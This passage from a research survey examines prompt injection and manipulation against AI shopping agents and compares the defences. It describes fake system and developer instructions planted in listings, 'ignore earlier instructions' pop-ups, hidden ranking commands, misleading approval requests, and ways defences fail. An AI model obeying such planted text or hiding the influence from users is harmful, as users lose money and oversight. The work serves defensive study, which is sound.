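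Suppose a seller rewrites an accurate kettle description so that a particular model is more likely to choose the kettle. The new description is still accurate, the agent buys a kettle as requested, and anyone can read the text. The rewrite is marketing under all three tests, even though the seller wrote it for a model.

Listing a 1.2-litre kettle as holding 1.7 litres is an attack under the deception test but not under the audience test, because human shoppers see the same false number as the agent. The authority test gives no clear answer, because the agent followed its instructions correctly on the information it had, but the user receives a kettle they didn't ask for. A fake review is also visible to everyone, and it may lead only to a purchase that the user would have allowed.

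Hidden instructions are harder to classify. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes a merchant with no access to credentials or payment systems who hides a command in a product description, telling the agent to rank that product first. The paper treats this as an attack, and the audience test gives the same result. The deception test doesn't settle the matter, because a command is neither true nor false. Under the authority test, the answer depends on what the user delegated. An agent asked to buy any kettle under £40 has stayed within its instructions, but one asked to buy the best has let the seller make the user's decision.

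In some cases, the tests give the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on a public competition, includes a product page with a fake developer's note. The user wants a single pack of coffee, but the note claims that the page's code has mixed up the options and urges the agent to select the three-pack without telling the user. The claim is false, and the note is aimed at software and contradicts the user's request.

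| Content | Is it false? | Does the agent exceed the user's request? | Is it hidden from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate copy tuned to a model | No | No | No, but a model is the intended reader |
| False specification | Yes | Unclear: the agent may buy a product that doesn't meet the request | No |
| Fake review | Yes | Not if the product meets the user's stated limits | No |
| Hidden instruction to rank a product first | Not necessarily | Depends on whether the user asked for the best product or any suitable one | Yes |
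| Clearly labeled sponsored card | No | No | No |

The audience test may also become less useful as shops adapt to agents. In some experiments, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) replaced the shop's page with a ranked list of product data. If shops served agents this way, people wouldn't normally see any of the content, so content would no longer be suspicious just because it was hidden from them.

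### How much accurate wording can change a choice

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They copied real listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, and tested three models from 2025. In one experiment, they recorded what each agent bought in 200 trials. They then gave another model a screenshot, one product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. They repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

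The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but in the quarter of cases with a significant difference, the gains ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points. A seller could keep rewriting until one version worked.

A model told not to invent features may still invent them. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents wrote descriptions for competing software tools, instructed only to compete. With every model tested, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could do. With one model, the claims became so exaggerated that buyers resorted to choosing by position in the list. A seller who leaves copywriting to a model could therefore move from accurate copy to a false specification without intending to.

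Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of a sales phrase in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices that the product wins when it costs a fraction *g* more than the other, the phrase's price-equivalent is

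PE = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones influenced GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as much as a 12.9% price difference, which would be about £4.50 on a £34.99 kettle. A neutral sentence had the effect of only a 2.0% difference. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with the added sentence, whichever sentence it was, so an ordinary success rate would not have shown the gap between them.

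A true phrase can also be harmful. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten. The two descriptions state the same fact, so checking whether each is true wouldn't reveal the problem.

The effects vary widely between models. The claim about 10,000 customers was worth only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. The effects may also be smaller in a real shop, where products differ in price and quality. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that simple nudges dominated agents' choices when price and ratings gave them no reason to prefer one product.

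### Whether agents ignore sponsored products

Allouah and colleagues also generated 500 random page arrangements for each category. They varied the products' positions, prices and ratings, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Their statistical model gives each product a utility *U*, and the probability that the agent chooses product *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

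If a product starts with probability *p* and a change to the page raises its utility by β, its new probability is

*p*′ = *p* · e^β / (1 − *p* + *p* · e^β)

The "Overall Pick" label, for example, had a β of 1.897 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would raise a product's chance of purchase from 10% to 42.6%. The "Sponsored" label lowered a 10% chance to about 8% or 9%, depending on the model, so the agents penalized sponsored products slightly.

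But sellers pay for sponsored cards to get a better position, and all three models were more likely to choose products in the top row. The estimates below add the published effects of the sponsored label and the top row for a product that starts in the bottom row with a 10% chance of being chosen.

| Model | With the label, same position | With the label, moved to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 25% |
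| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 11% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An agent can therefore recognize an ad, trust it slightly less, and still buy the product more often because of where the ad appears.

Nitu and colleagues found that agents used online ads when the ads helped with their task. A sponsored kettle is a plausible answer to a request for a kettle, so an agent has a reason to consider it.

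In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer agents still found the best product. They built nine imitation marketplaces and wrote requests that each had a single best answer. Every task had two versions with the same products and facts. In one, the marketplace used eight kinds of steering, including sponsored slots, biased ranking, scarcity notices and prices that left out part of the cost until later. The steering used no false facts, and the agent could find every relevant fact before buying.

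Across five models from different developers, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it. The table shows how some kinds of steering affected GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort on the general shopping site.

| Steering on the page | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 |
| Sponsored slots only | 38 of 60 |
| Biased ranking only | 45 of 60 |
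| Delayed prices only | 50 of 60 |
| Scarcity and popularity notices only | 59 of 60 |
| All eight kinds | 31 of 60 |

Clearly labeled sponsored slots, which are marketing under all three tests, did more damage than any other single kind of steering. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. The agent then looked at the product in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Agents had often looked at the product and rejected it when it was outside the slot, so the slot did more than draw attention to it.

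The delayed-price results also show that true information can mislead. The search page displayed the correct price for the basic version of a product, but the user's request required a more expensive version. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, bought the product with the delayed price in 35 of 60 runs, although it wasn't the best choice. Li and colleagues note that regulators restrict some of these practices because true statements can create a false impression. A deception test that checks each sentence separately would therefore miss such practices.

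With all eight kinds of steering, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. This improvement disappeared on a site with 2,112 products per task, where the model found the best product in 90.0% of runs without steering but in none of the 50 runs with it. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

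These figures probably overstate the loss from ordinary advertising. Li and colleagues never let the marketplace promote the best product, but in practice a sponsored kettle may be the one the user should buy. They also counted any purchase other than the best product as a failure, even if it was almost as good.

Stronger models may not always be harder to steer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) reports that DECEPTICON, a 2025 benchmark, found larger models more susceptible to manipulative website designs. DECEPTICON covered other tricks, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so its result may not conflict with the finding that stronger models are harder to steer.

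### Sellers who lie or give orders

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The agents exchanged messages instead of reading web pages, but the businesses also had written descriptions much like a marketplace seller's listing. The researchers compared honest descriptions with five manipulative ones:

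- false awards and certifications
- invented reviews and popularity claims
- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- a fake system instruction to choose the business
- a fake emergency message claiming that competitors were closed or under investigation

The first three could also influence a person, while the last two imitate instructions to software. The researchers measured how many payments each manipulative business received, out of a possible three.

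The manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency message in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Fake instructions often led these three to send all their payments to the manipulative business, and false awards and popularity claims also swayed the two small models.

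However, a business could gain a large advantage without lying. In another test, agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third in most settings. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even models that resisted the false claims favored the first offer.

The same contrast may exist in newer models. Two leading 2026 models rarely clicked injected buttons in *ANGLER*, but *CAVEAT* shows that labeled ads and biased rankings could still divert GPT-5.6 Sol. It's harder to train a shopping agent to ignore a product near the top of the page than to ignore a stranger's orders, because the product might be the right one. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't measure the contrast directly.

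Hidden instructions can also spread through competition. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) tested instructions for AI search engines to favor a product. When one seller used the technique, competitors had a reason to copy it, but as more did so, all of them appeared less often in the results. Sellers could also tell the model not to mention the instruction to the user. Concealing it is a strong sign of an attack even if the product is good, because it prevents the user from judging the recommendation.

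### The case for leaving influence out of the threat model

Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews that change which product an agent prefers. Their defence, Prismata, lets an agent read and do only what its task requires. If a user asks for the best-reviewed kettle, the agent needs permission to read reviews and to buy a kettle. Removing either permission would make the task impossible, so Prismata can't stop a fake review from changing the choice.

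The exclusion depends on the attacker's goal rather than identity. Villa and Tan's threat model includes marketplace sellers. If a seller's listing tells the agent to reset the user's password, Prismata should stop the attack, because buying a kettle doesn't require access to account settings. If the listing persuades the agent to buy the seller's kettle, the agent hasn't used any extra permission.

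Villa and Tan call fake reviews "a platform moderation problem that predates web agents entirely". People, like agents, buy bad products because of fake reviews, and shops already have staff and software to find those reviews. An agent can't tell from a page whether a reviewer owned the product, but the shop may have the purchase records.

A narrow threat model is also more practical. Every listing is meant to sell something, so if any influence on a purchase counted as an attack, every honest seller would be an attacker. Researchers would then need to know which product the agent should have bought. They can know this in *CAVEAT*, where each task has one correct answer, but most people don't fully state their preferences.

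### The case for including it

A fake review, a hidden command or a false specification can each lead an agent to pay £39 for a poor kettle, and the user's loss is the same in each case. Permission to spend money is also one of the most valuable permissions an agent has. A seller who wins a £39 sale this way may do more harm than an attacker who makes the agent post an unwanted comment, even though only the comment exceeds the agent's permissions.

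An old problem can also grow when agents do the shopping. Human shoppers differ from one another, but many users may run the same model, so a seller who finds wording that works on that model can use it on all of their agents. Allouah and colleagues found that agents sometimes concentrated their purchases on a few products and never chose certain brands. Moderators also can't rely on shoppers to report text that only agents see.

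Under Iqbal's rule, a steered purchase would count as an attack because the seller can't make the sale without the agent. But an honest seller also needs the agent, so the rule doesn't separate fraud from good marketing.

Villa and Tan's exclusion is reasonable for testing a defence that controls permissions, but it would be a poor basis for telling users that an agent is safe to shop with. They suggest that the model's own reasoning is better suited to handling fake reviews, so somebody still has to test that reasoning. Li and colleagues show one way to do this without calling every marketplace an attacker, by separating steering from deliberate attacks on the agent but still measuring how often the user gets a worse product.

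### How the choice changes an attack success rate

Studies score similar events differently. Villa and Tan count an attack as successful if the agent interacts with injected content, for example by clicking a malicious link. A fake review that only changed which kettle the agent chose would not count. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a malicious reviewer tries to stop the agent from buying the product that fits the user's request, and the attack counts as successful if the agent visits that product's page but selects a different item.

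*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) scores the attack and the user's task separately. If a malicious review recommends a particular alternative and the agent buys it, the attack counts as a success, but the purchase does not by itself count as failing the task.

An invented example shows how much the three tests could change a result. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with each of the five kinds of content in the earlier table, and in every trial the agent buys a kettle listed as meeting the user's limits. The agent buys a kettle worse than the best one available in 10 trials with tuned copy, 40 with a false specification, 25 with a fake review, 5 with a hidden instruction and 35 with a sponsored card.

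| What the researchers count | Trials included | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any worse purchase | 500 | 115 | 23% |
| Worse purchases caused by false content | 200 | 65 | 32.5% |
| Worse purchases caused by hidden content | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Actions beyond permission to buy a listed kettle | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The agent made the same 115 bad purchases in every row. The deception test raises the rate because it removes many trials in which the agent chose well. If the researchers kept all 500 trials and counted only the 65 purchases caused by false content, the rate would fall to 13%.

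Experiments on steering also need a comparison without the seller's content, since the agent might have bought that seller's kettle anyway. The content's effect is

effect = P(buys the seller's kettle | content) − P(buys the seller's kettle | no content)

If an agent buys a particular kettle in 25% of trials without a fake review and 30% with one, the review raised the purchase rate by only five percentage points. Reporting the 30% as an attack success rate would make the review look six times as effective as it was. Subtracting the baseline matters much less when the attack tries to steal a card number, because an agent would almost never send one to a stranger without an attack.

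## How defences depend on the assumed attacker

An ad blocker can protect a shopping agent from the company behind a banner on a product page, but not from the seller who wrote the listing. Newer defences cover more outside attackers, but nearly all these defences have to trust the shop. A low attack success rate is therefore informative only if readers also know which attacker the researchers tested and whom the defence trusts.

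### Ad blocking

Ad blockers use lists of rules that match the addresses ads load from and the page elements that hold them. When a rule matches, the browser either doesn't fetch the banner or hides it. The user loses little, because few tasks need a banner. The user also has to trust only the people who maintain the lists.

Sponsored cards are harder to block because the shop usually serves them itself, in the same layout as its other listings. A blocking rule has to rely on a label or class name that the shop can change. Blocking the cards would stop sellers from buying a better position, but a seller could put the same injection in an ordinary listing, which the agent has to read.

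Some researchers hoped to avoid the weaknesses of rules by recognising ads from their appearance. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) showed in *AdVersarial* that small changes to images could fool all seven detectors they attacked. An ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an attacker can study a copy of it. In one attack, a picture that one Facebook user uploaded made the blocker remove another user's post. Those detectors are old, but a seller could similarly fool any defence that lets a model choose what to hide, and make it hide a competitor's kettle.

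### Hiding frames and detecting injections

Chrome's agent hides frames from its model if their origins are unrelated to the user's task, according to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. A separate model, which sees no web content, also checks each action. Hiding frames requires no cooperation from the shop and should stop most ads bought through exchanges, since these usually sit in cross-origin frames.

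A payment company's frame would presumably stay visible, because the agent needs it to check out. Iqbal points out a larger gap, which is that text an outside script writes into the shop's own document has the shop's origin and passes Chrome's check. Native ads and sellers' listings can reach the model in the same way.

A detector looks for injections in the content itself, so in principle it can work whether they come from a banner, a listing, a script widget or a dishonest site. BrowseSafe, a 2025 project on prompt injection in AI browsers, combines several layers of defence of this kind. But an attacker can keep rewriting an injection until the detector misses it. The obstacle ad in *AdInject*, for example, contained no override command for a detector to find, and warnings to the agent did little against it.

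Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. In a million pages, it would flag 95 real injections and about 10,000 clean pages, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. An agent that stopped at every alarm would be annoying to use, and if it asked the user about each one, the user would learn to ignore the warnings.

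### Masking untrusted content

Untrusted Content Masking hides outsiders' material from the agent without judging whether it is malicious. The shop labels every part of the page that it can't vouch for, such as reviews, marketplace listings and ads. Software then replaces each part with a numbered placeholder, such as "review 3", before the agent sees the page. The agent still sees the layout, the menus and the shop's buttons.

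If the agent needs information from review 3, it sends a question to a second, isolated model and specifies the form of the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from at most ten options. The second model reads the review and answers, and software rejects any answer in the wrong form. An injection in the review might take over the second model completely, but that model can't pass on a sentence telling the agent to visit another site.

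The design assumes that the attacker can write anything in an untrusted area and that any model reading that text will obey it, but it relies on the site owner being honest and the labels being correct. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took between 15 and 30 rules per site.

The researchers tested the design on GitLab with strengthened versions of 12 attacks from *WASP*, which hid instructions in the description of a software issue. The attacks succeeded in 17% of tests against an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, and in none with masking. When the researchers wrongly labeled the issue description as trusted, the attacks succeeded in 6% of tests.

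A labelling mistake could be more serious than the 6% suggests. The mislabelled element contained the attack, so masking gave no protection against it. The only remaining defence was Claude's own resistance, perhaps helped by a warning in the agent's instructions about malicious content. A model more susceptible to such attacks might have followed them far more often. With only 12 attacks, the difference between 6% and 17% is also uncertain.

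Mistakes become more likely when the site owner doesn't supply labels. The researchers handled that case by having a model write the labeling rules from a copy of the page with all its text removed, so that no injection could influence the model. Its rules caught every type of element that people had labeled untrusted on Reddit, but missed about 7% of the types on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab, and an attacker needs only one missed element that they can write in.

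### Inferring who wrote each part

Villa and Tan designed Prismata to work without labels from the shop. It decides what the agent may see and press in several steps.

For each button, link or form field, Prismata takes the chain of nested containers from the top of the page down to that element. It gives a model only this chain and the user's task, and the model decides whether the task needs the element. On the kettle page, the chain for a "Change password" button runs through the account menu and contains no reviews, so a malicious review can't affect the decision to disable the button.

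Prismata labels each part of a page by its kind of author, such as a user or a marketplace seller. It starts at the outermost container and works inward, labeling each container before reading what is inside. A heading such as "Customer reviews" can mark everything below it as users' content, and nothing inside can get a more trusted label.

Another model sees the task but none of the page, and decides which kinds of author the task requires. Software then removes content from the others. Content that the task requires but outsiders wrote becomes read-only. Each element *e* gets the lower of two permissions, one based on the task and the other on who wrote it:

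permission(*e*) = min( task permission(*e*), author permission(*e*) )

The attacker can influence both only if their text is on the chain to a usable element and no heading or other clue comes before it. Villa and Tan found this arrangement in 94 of 90,408 instances of untrusted content, or about 0.1%.

This figure is not the chance that an attack will succeed, because an attacker can search for a favourable place. Villa and Tan reduce it to 0.017% by leaving out ordinary links. They assume that following a link within a well-built site changes nothing, and they don't consider links to other sites. The lower figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk from advertisers, who usually want the agent to follow a link to another site.

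In the main tests, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini was shown pop-ups that imitated ads. Without Prismata, a pop-up offering a shortcut succeeded in 63.9% of runs, a false notice that the task was complete succeeded in 92.5%, and a command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in every run. With Prismata, the shortcut succeeded in 2.1% of runs and the other two never succeeded. The average success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%.

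Pop-up ads are a favourable test for Prismata because no task needs them, so it can remove them. A seller's listing has to stay visible if the agent is shopping, and Villa and Tan didn't test malicious listings separately. They also left out attacks in images, so Prismata offers no protection against an altered product photo.

### Tracing scripts and planning one element at a time

Prismata infers who wrote an element from clues in the markup. Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead traces the scripts behind each element, using a technique from earlier research on ad blocking. His crawl of popular sites traced scripts the same way. INTACT treats an element as third-party if its script came from another company or can't be identified.

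INTACT also changes how the agent plans. A model first goes through the page in sections and picks the one best suited to the task. It then processes the elements in that section one at a time and decides whether the task requires clicking, typing in or selecting each one. For each decision, it gets the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, such as "typed in a field two elements back", but not the text of any other element.

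Suppose a note in the banner tells the agent to press the shop's "Buy now" button. The model reads the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, so it doesn't see the note when deciding whether to press the button. The harness checks that each planned step is possible on its element, so it would not allow a click on the note, which isn't clickable. It also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

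In Iqbal's tests on 1,091 real pages, the model was told to obey injections. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and each of these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

The result depended strongly on what the attacker wanted. Only 8 of 545 attacks succeeded when the attacker asked the agent to click someone else's button or link, compared with 132 of 546 when the attacker asked it to use the attacker's own form field or button. In most of those 132 cases, the planner chose to press a button marked "Continue", which looks like a normal next step when the model sees nothing else. The planner never copied the private data that these attacks asked for.

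The kettle advertiser may only need a click on its own link. INTACT keeps a banner from controlling the shop's button, but if the banner's own link looks useful, the user has to refuse it.

INTACT also trusts whatever the shop's own server sends, which often includes descriptions written by sellers. A malicious description still couldn't influence decisions about other elements. But if a seller could add a link to the description, INTACT would treat the link as the shop's own and follow it without asking.

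### Fixing in advance how the agent uses an answer

With Untrusted Content Masking, the isolated model's answer goes back to the main model, which is free to decide what to do with it. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, because an outsider who controls the answer may influence the next action in ways nobody planned.

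An agent can also choose the right action and then click in the wrong place. Choudhary and colleagues showed this with the agent from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. That agent writes its program before it sees the page, then uses a vision model to find buttons on the unmasked screen. The user asked the agent to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, planted content made the vision model return the position of another post's downvote button, and the program clicked it.

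Secure-CUA masks untrusted areas and then has the main model write a short program for the next action only. On the kettle page, the program might contain the question of whether the kettle in listing 4 holds 1.7 litres, with instructions to open the listing if the answer is yes and scroll down if it is no. The program fixes the question and the effect of each answer before any model reads the listing. An isolated model then answers the question. Another model finds the place to click on the masked page, where a banner can't imitate the shop's controls.

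Secure-CUA can also handle free text without showing it to the main model. If the user wants to copy a review into a form, the program uses a symbol in place of the review. The software finds the form field first and inserts the text afterwards, so instructions in the review can't change where the text goes.

Choudhary and colleagues prove mathematically that outsiders can influence the agent only in the ways each program allows. The proof assumes that all attacker-controlled content is labeled correctly, and in the experiments people wrote the labeling rules by hand. The main experiments measured only ordinary tasks, so they provide no attack success rate for Secure-CUA.

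### Writing the program before reading the page

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Baya, whose model writes a program for the whole task before it receives any live content. Before any tasks begin, the researchers build a catalogue of trusted operations for each site, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket.

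The program might search for kettles, discard those over £40 or under 1.7 litres, sort the rest by rating and put the first in the basket. Baya tests the program on invented data and then runs it on the real site. The program can call a language model to interpret free text such as reviews, but that model can't act on the site. A malicious listing might change a value or determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new operation.

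If the program fails, Baya may rewrite it up to three times. This could expose the planning model to an injection, for example if an error message repeated a product's description. Baya therefore passes back only messages from the trusted operations, and these must not contain anything taken from the site's content.

In tests using *WASP*, no attacks succeeded against Baya, compared with 16.2% against a conventional agent that could use the same operations and 25.5% against one that used only a browser. The attacks came from users' posts on GitLab and a forum. Chow and colleagues also include sellers and advertisers in their threat model, but exclude the case where a seller tricks the agent into buying a counterfeit.

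Baya depends on both the site's operator and whoever builds the catalogue being trustworthy. Building the catalogue can take a lot of work. The forum had only 16 operations that programs could call directly, which covered about a third of its tasks, so the researchers had to add others by automating the browser. Building it automatically would require a model to explore the live site, where an injection could influence which operations the agent later trusts.

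### The cost when a task needs outsiders' content

The table shows what each design cost on ordinary tasks with no attack. The benchmarks and models differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | Result without it | Result with it | Extra time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Most tasks completed | About the same | Cost per task rose by up to 84% |
| Prismata | 29.9% of tasks completed | 26.6% | Model costs rose by 47% |
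| INTACT | 59.3% of plans judged appropriate | 56.2% | Planning took 34 times as long and cost about twice as much |
| Secure-CUA | 55.1% of tasks completed | 53.6% | Tasks took about three times as long |
| Baya | 66.7% of tasks completed, with the same operations available | 77.8% | Tasks took 327 seconds, up from 87 |

Prismata's loss of 3.3 percentage points means it completed about 11% fewer tasks. INTACT's figures come from a model's judgements of plans that nobody carried out. The model gave no clear verdict on about a third of the plans, but rated 10.0% of INTACT's inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's. INTACT's planner also can't compare information from different elements, which is a serious limitation for shopping because it can't, for example, choose the cheapest of several kettles.

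Restricting answers to fixed forms also makes some tasks impossible. An agent using Untrusted Content Masking can't report which new feature a GitLab issue requests, because the answer is free text. In the *Secure-CUA* experiments, 47.6% of the agents' questions about untrusted content needed free-text answers.

Even a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker some influence. In one example from the masking research, the user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks about each one and acts on the first yes. An attacker who gets a false yes for their own project can make the agent invite the colleague to that project instead. A kettle seller could use the same method if the agent asked whether each listed kettle held 1.7 litres and bought the first one that got a yes.

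The agent could reduce this risk by asking about all the listings before choosing, and treating more than one yes as suspicious. That works for a project with a unique name, but many honest kettles hold 1.7 litres, so several yeses would be normal. If the agent asks about each review separately, a malicious review can corrupt only its own answer. An attacker who controls 5 of 100 reviews can then change the count of positive reviews by at most five. If one model read all the reviews together, a single injection might change the whole result.

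None of these designs can tell whether a seller's claim is true. *Untrusted Content Masking* suggests extra rules and user confirmation for sensitive actions.

### Asking the user

INTACT asks the user for approval before acting on third-party elements, and Untrusted Content Masking can ask before it gives free text to the agent. When they ask, their protection depends on the user's decision. In INTACT's evaluation, with a model told to obey every injection, about 6.4% of all attacks would succeed if users approved half of the requests that the attacks produced.

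Users have some reason to approve requests without reading them. On ordinary tasks, about half of the INTACT plans that required consent did so because of a cookie or consent dialog. A user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may approve a malicious one out of habit. Fewer requests would help only if the agent still asked about the dangerous ones.

The approval request can also be misleading. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a malicious page influences how the agent describes the action it proposes. The attacker might push the important part out of view or get the agent to write a false summary. A user who reads the request carefully could then still authorise something other than what it describes.

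Irshad and colleagues' defence builds the approval request from the pending action, not from the agent's description of it. If the agent is about to submit a payment form, software reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form and checks whether they came from the user's instruction or from the page. The browser displays these details in its own interface, where the page can't alter them, and refuses the action unless the user approves. Just before carrying out the action, the browser checks that it hasn't changed.

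The 24 test scenarios included attacks that forged the approval request or swapped the action after approval. Without the card, at least 68% of attacks succeeded against each model, and none succeeded with it. Agents using the card completed 78% of legitimate tasks. However, a program stood in for the user and made the approval decisions, so the experiment shows that the card gave accurate information, but not that real people would read or understand it.

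An accurate approval card works best when the danger is visible in the action. A user buying a kettle from one shop should notice if the payment is going to a different company. But if the seller has lied about the kettle's capacity, the card will show the right shop and the correct price of £34.99, and the user will have no reason to refuse. The agent's final answer needs the same care as its approval requests, because in Hossen's tests the agent often ended by advising the user to approve access that the service had just blocked.

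### Which attackers each defence covers

In the table below, "tested" means researchers attacked the defence from that position or a similar one. "Claimed" means the design or its threat model covers the attacker, but the researchers reported no test from that position. "Excluded" means the researchers left the attacker out. "Not covered" means the defence has no specific protection against the attacker or its designers don't discuss the case.

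| Defence | Framed ad | Seller's text | Seller's image | Script widget | Dishonest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blocker | Claimed | Not covered | Not covered | Only scripts on its lists | Not covered |
| Chrome's frame hiding | Claimed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Claimed | Tested with users' posts | Claimed | Excluded | Excluded |
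| Prismata | Tested with pop-up ads | Claimed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| INTACT | Tested | Tested as text from a third party's script | Not covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Secure-CUA | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Baya | Claimed | Tested with users' posts | Not covered | Not covered | Excluded |
| Verifiable Action Card | Claimed | Tested as injected page text | Not covered | Tested for actions swapped after approval | Claimed |

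A hostile script widget can often do harm without using the agent, but it could also undermine some of these defences. INTACT's tracing code runs alongside the page's own scripts, so a hostile script could tamper with the record of who wrote what. Iqbal suggests moving the tracing into the browser, where page scripts couldn't reach it.

Excluding dishonest sites matters even for a user who visits only honest shops, because an agent that follows the kettle banner's link leaves the site whose owner the defence trusts. On the landing page, the advertiser could label its own injection as trusted content, or put it in the main document, where INTACT would treat it as first-party.

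*Untrusted Content Masking* proposes using the design only on approved sites and relying on detectors elsewhere. The advertiser's page would then be protected only by detectors, which are the weaker defence. An agent could avoid this problem by refusing to leave the approved sites during a purchase, but it couldn't then compare prices at shops that aren't approved.
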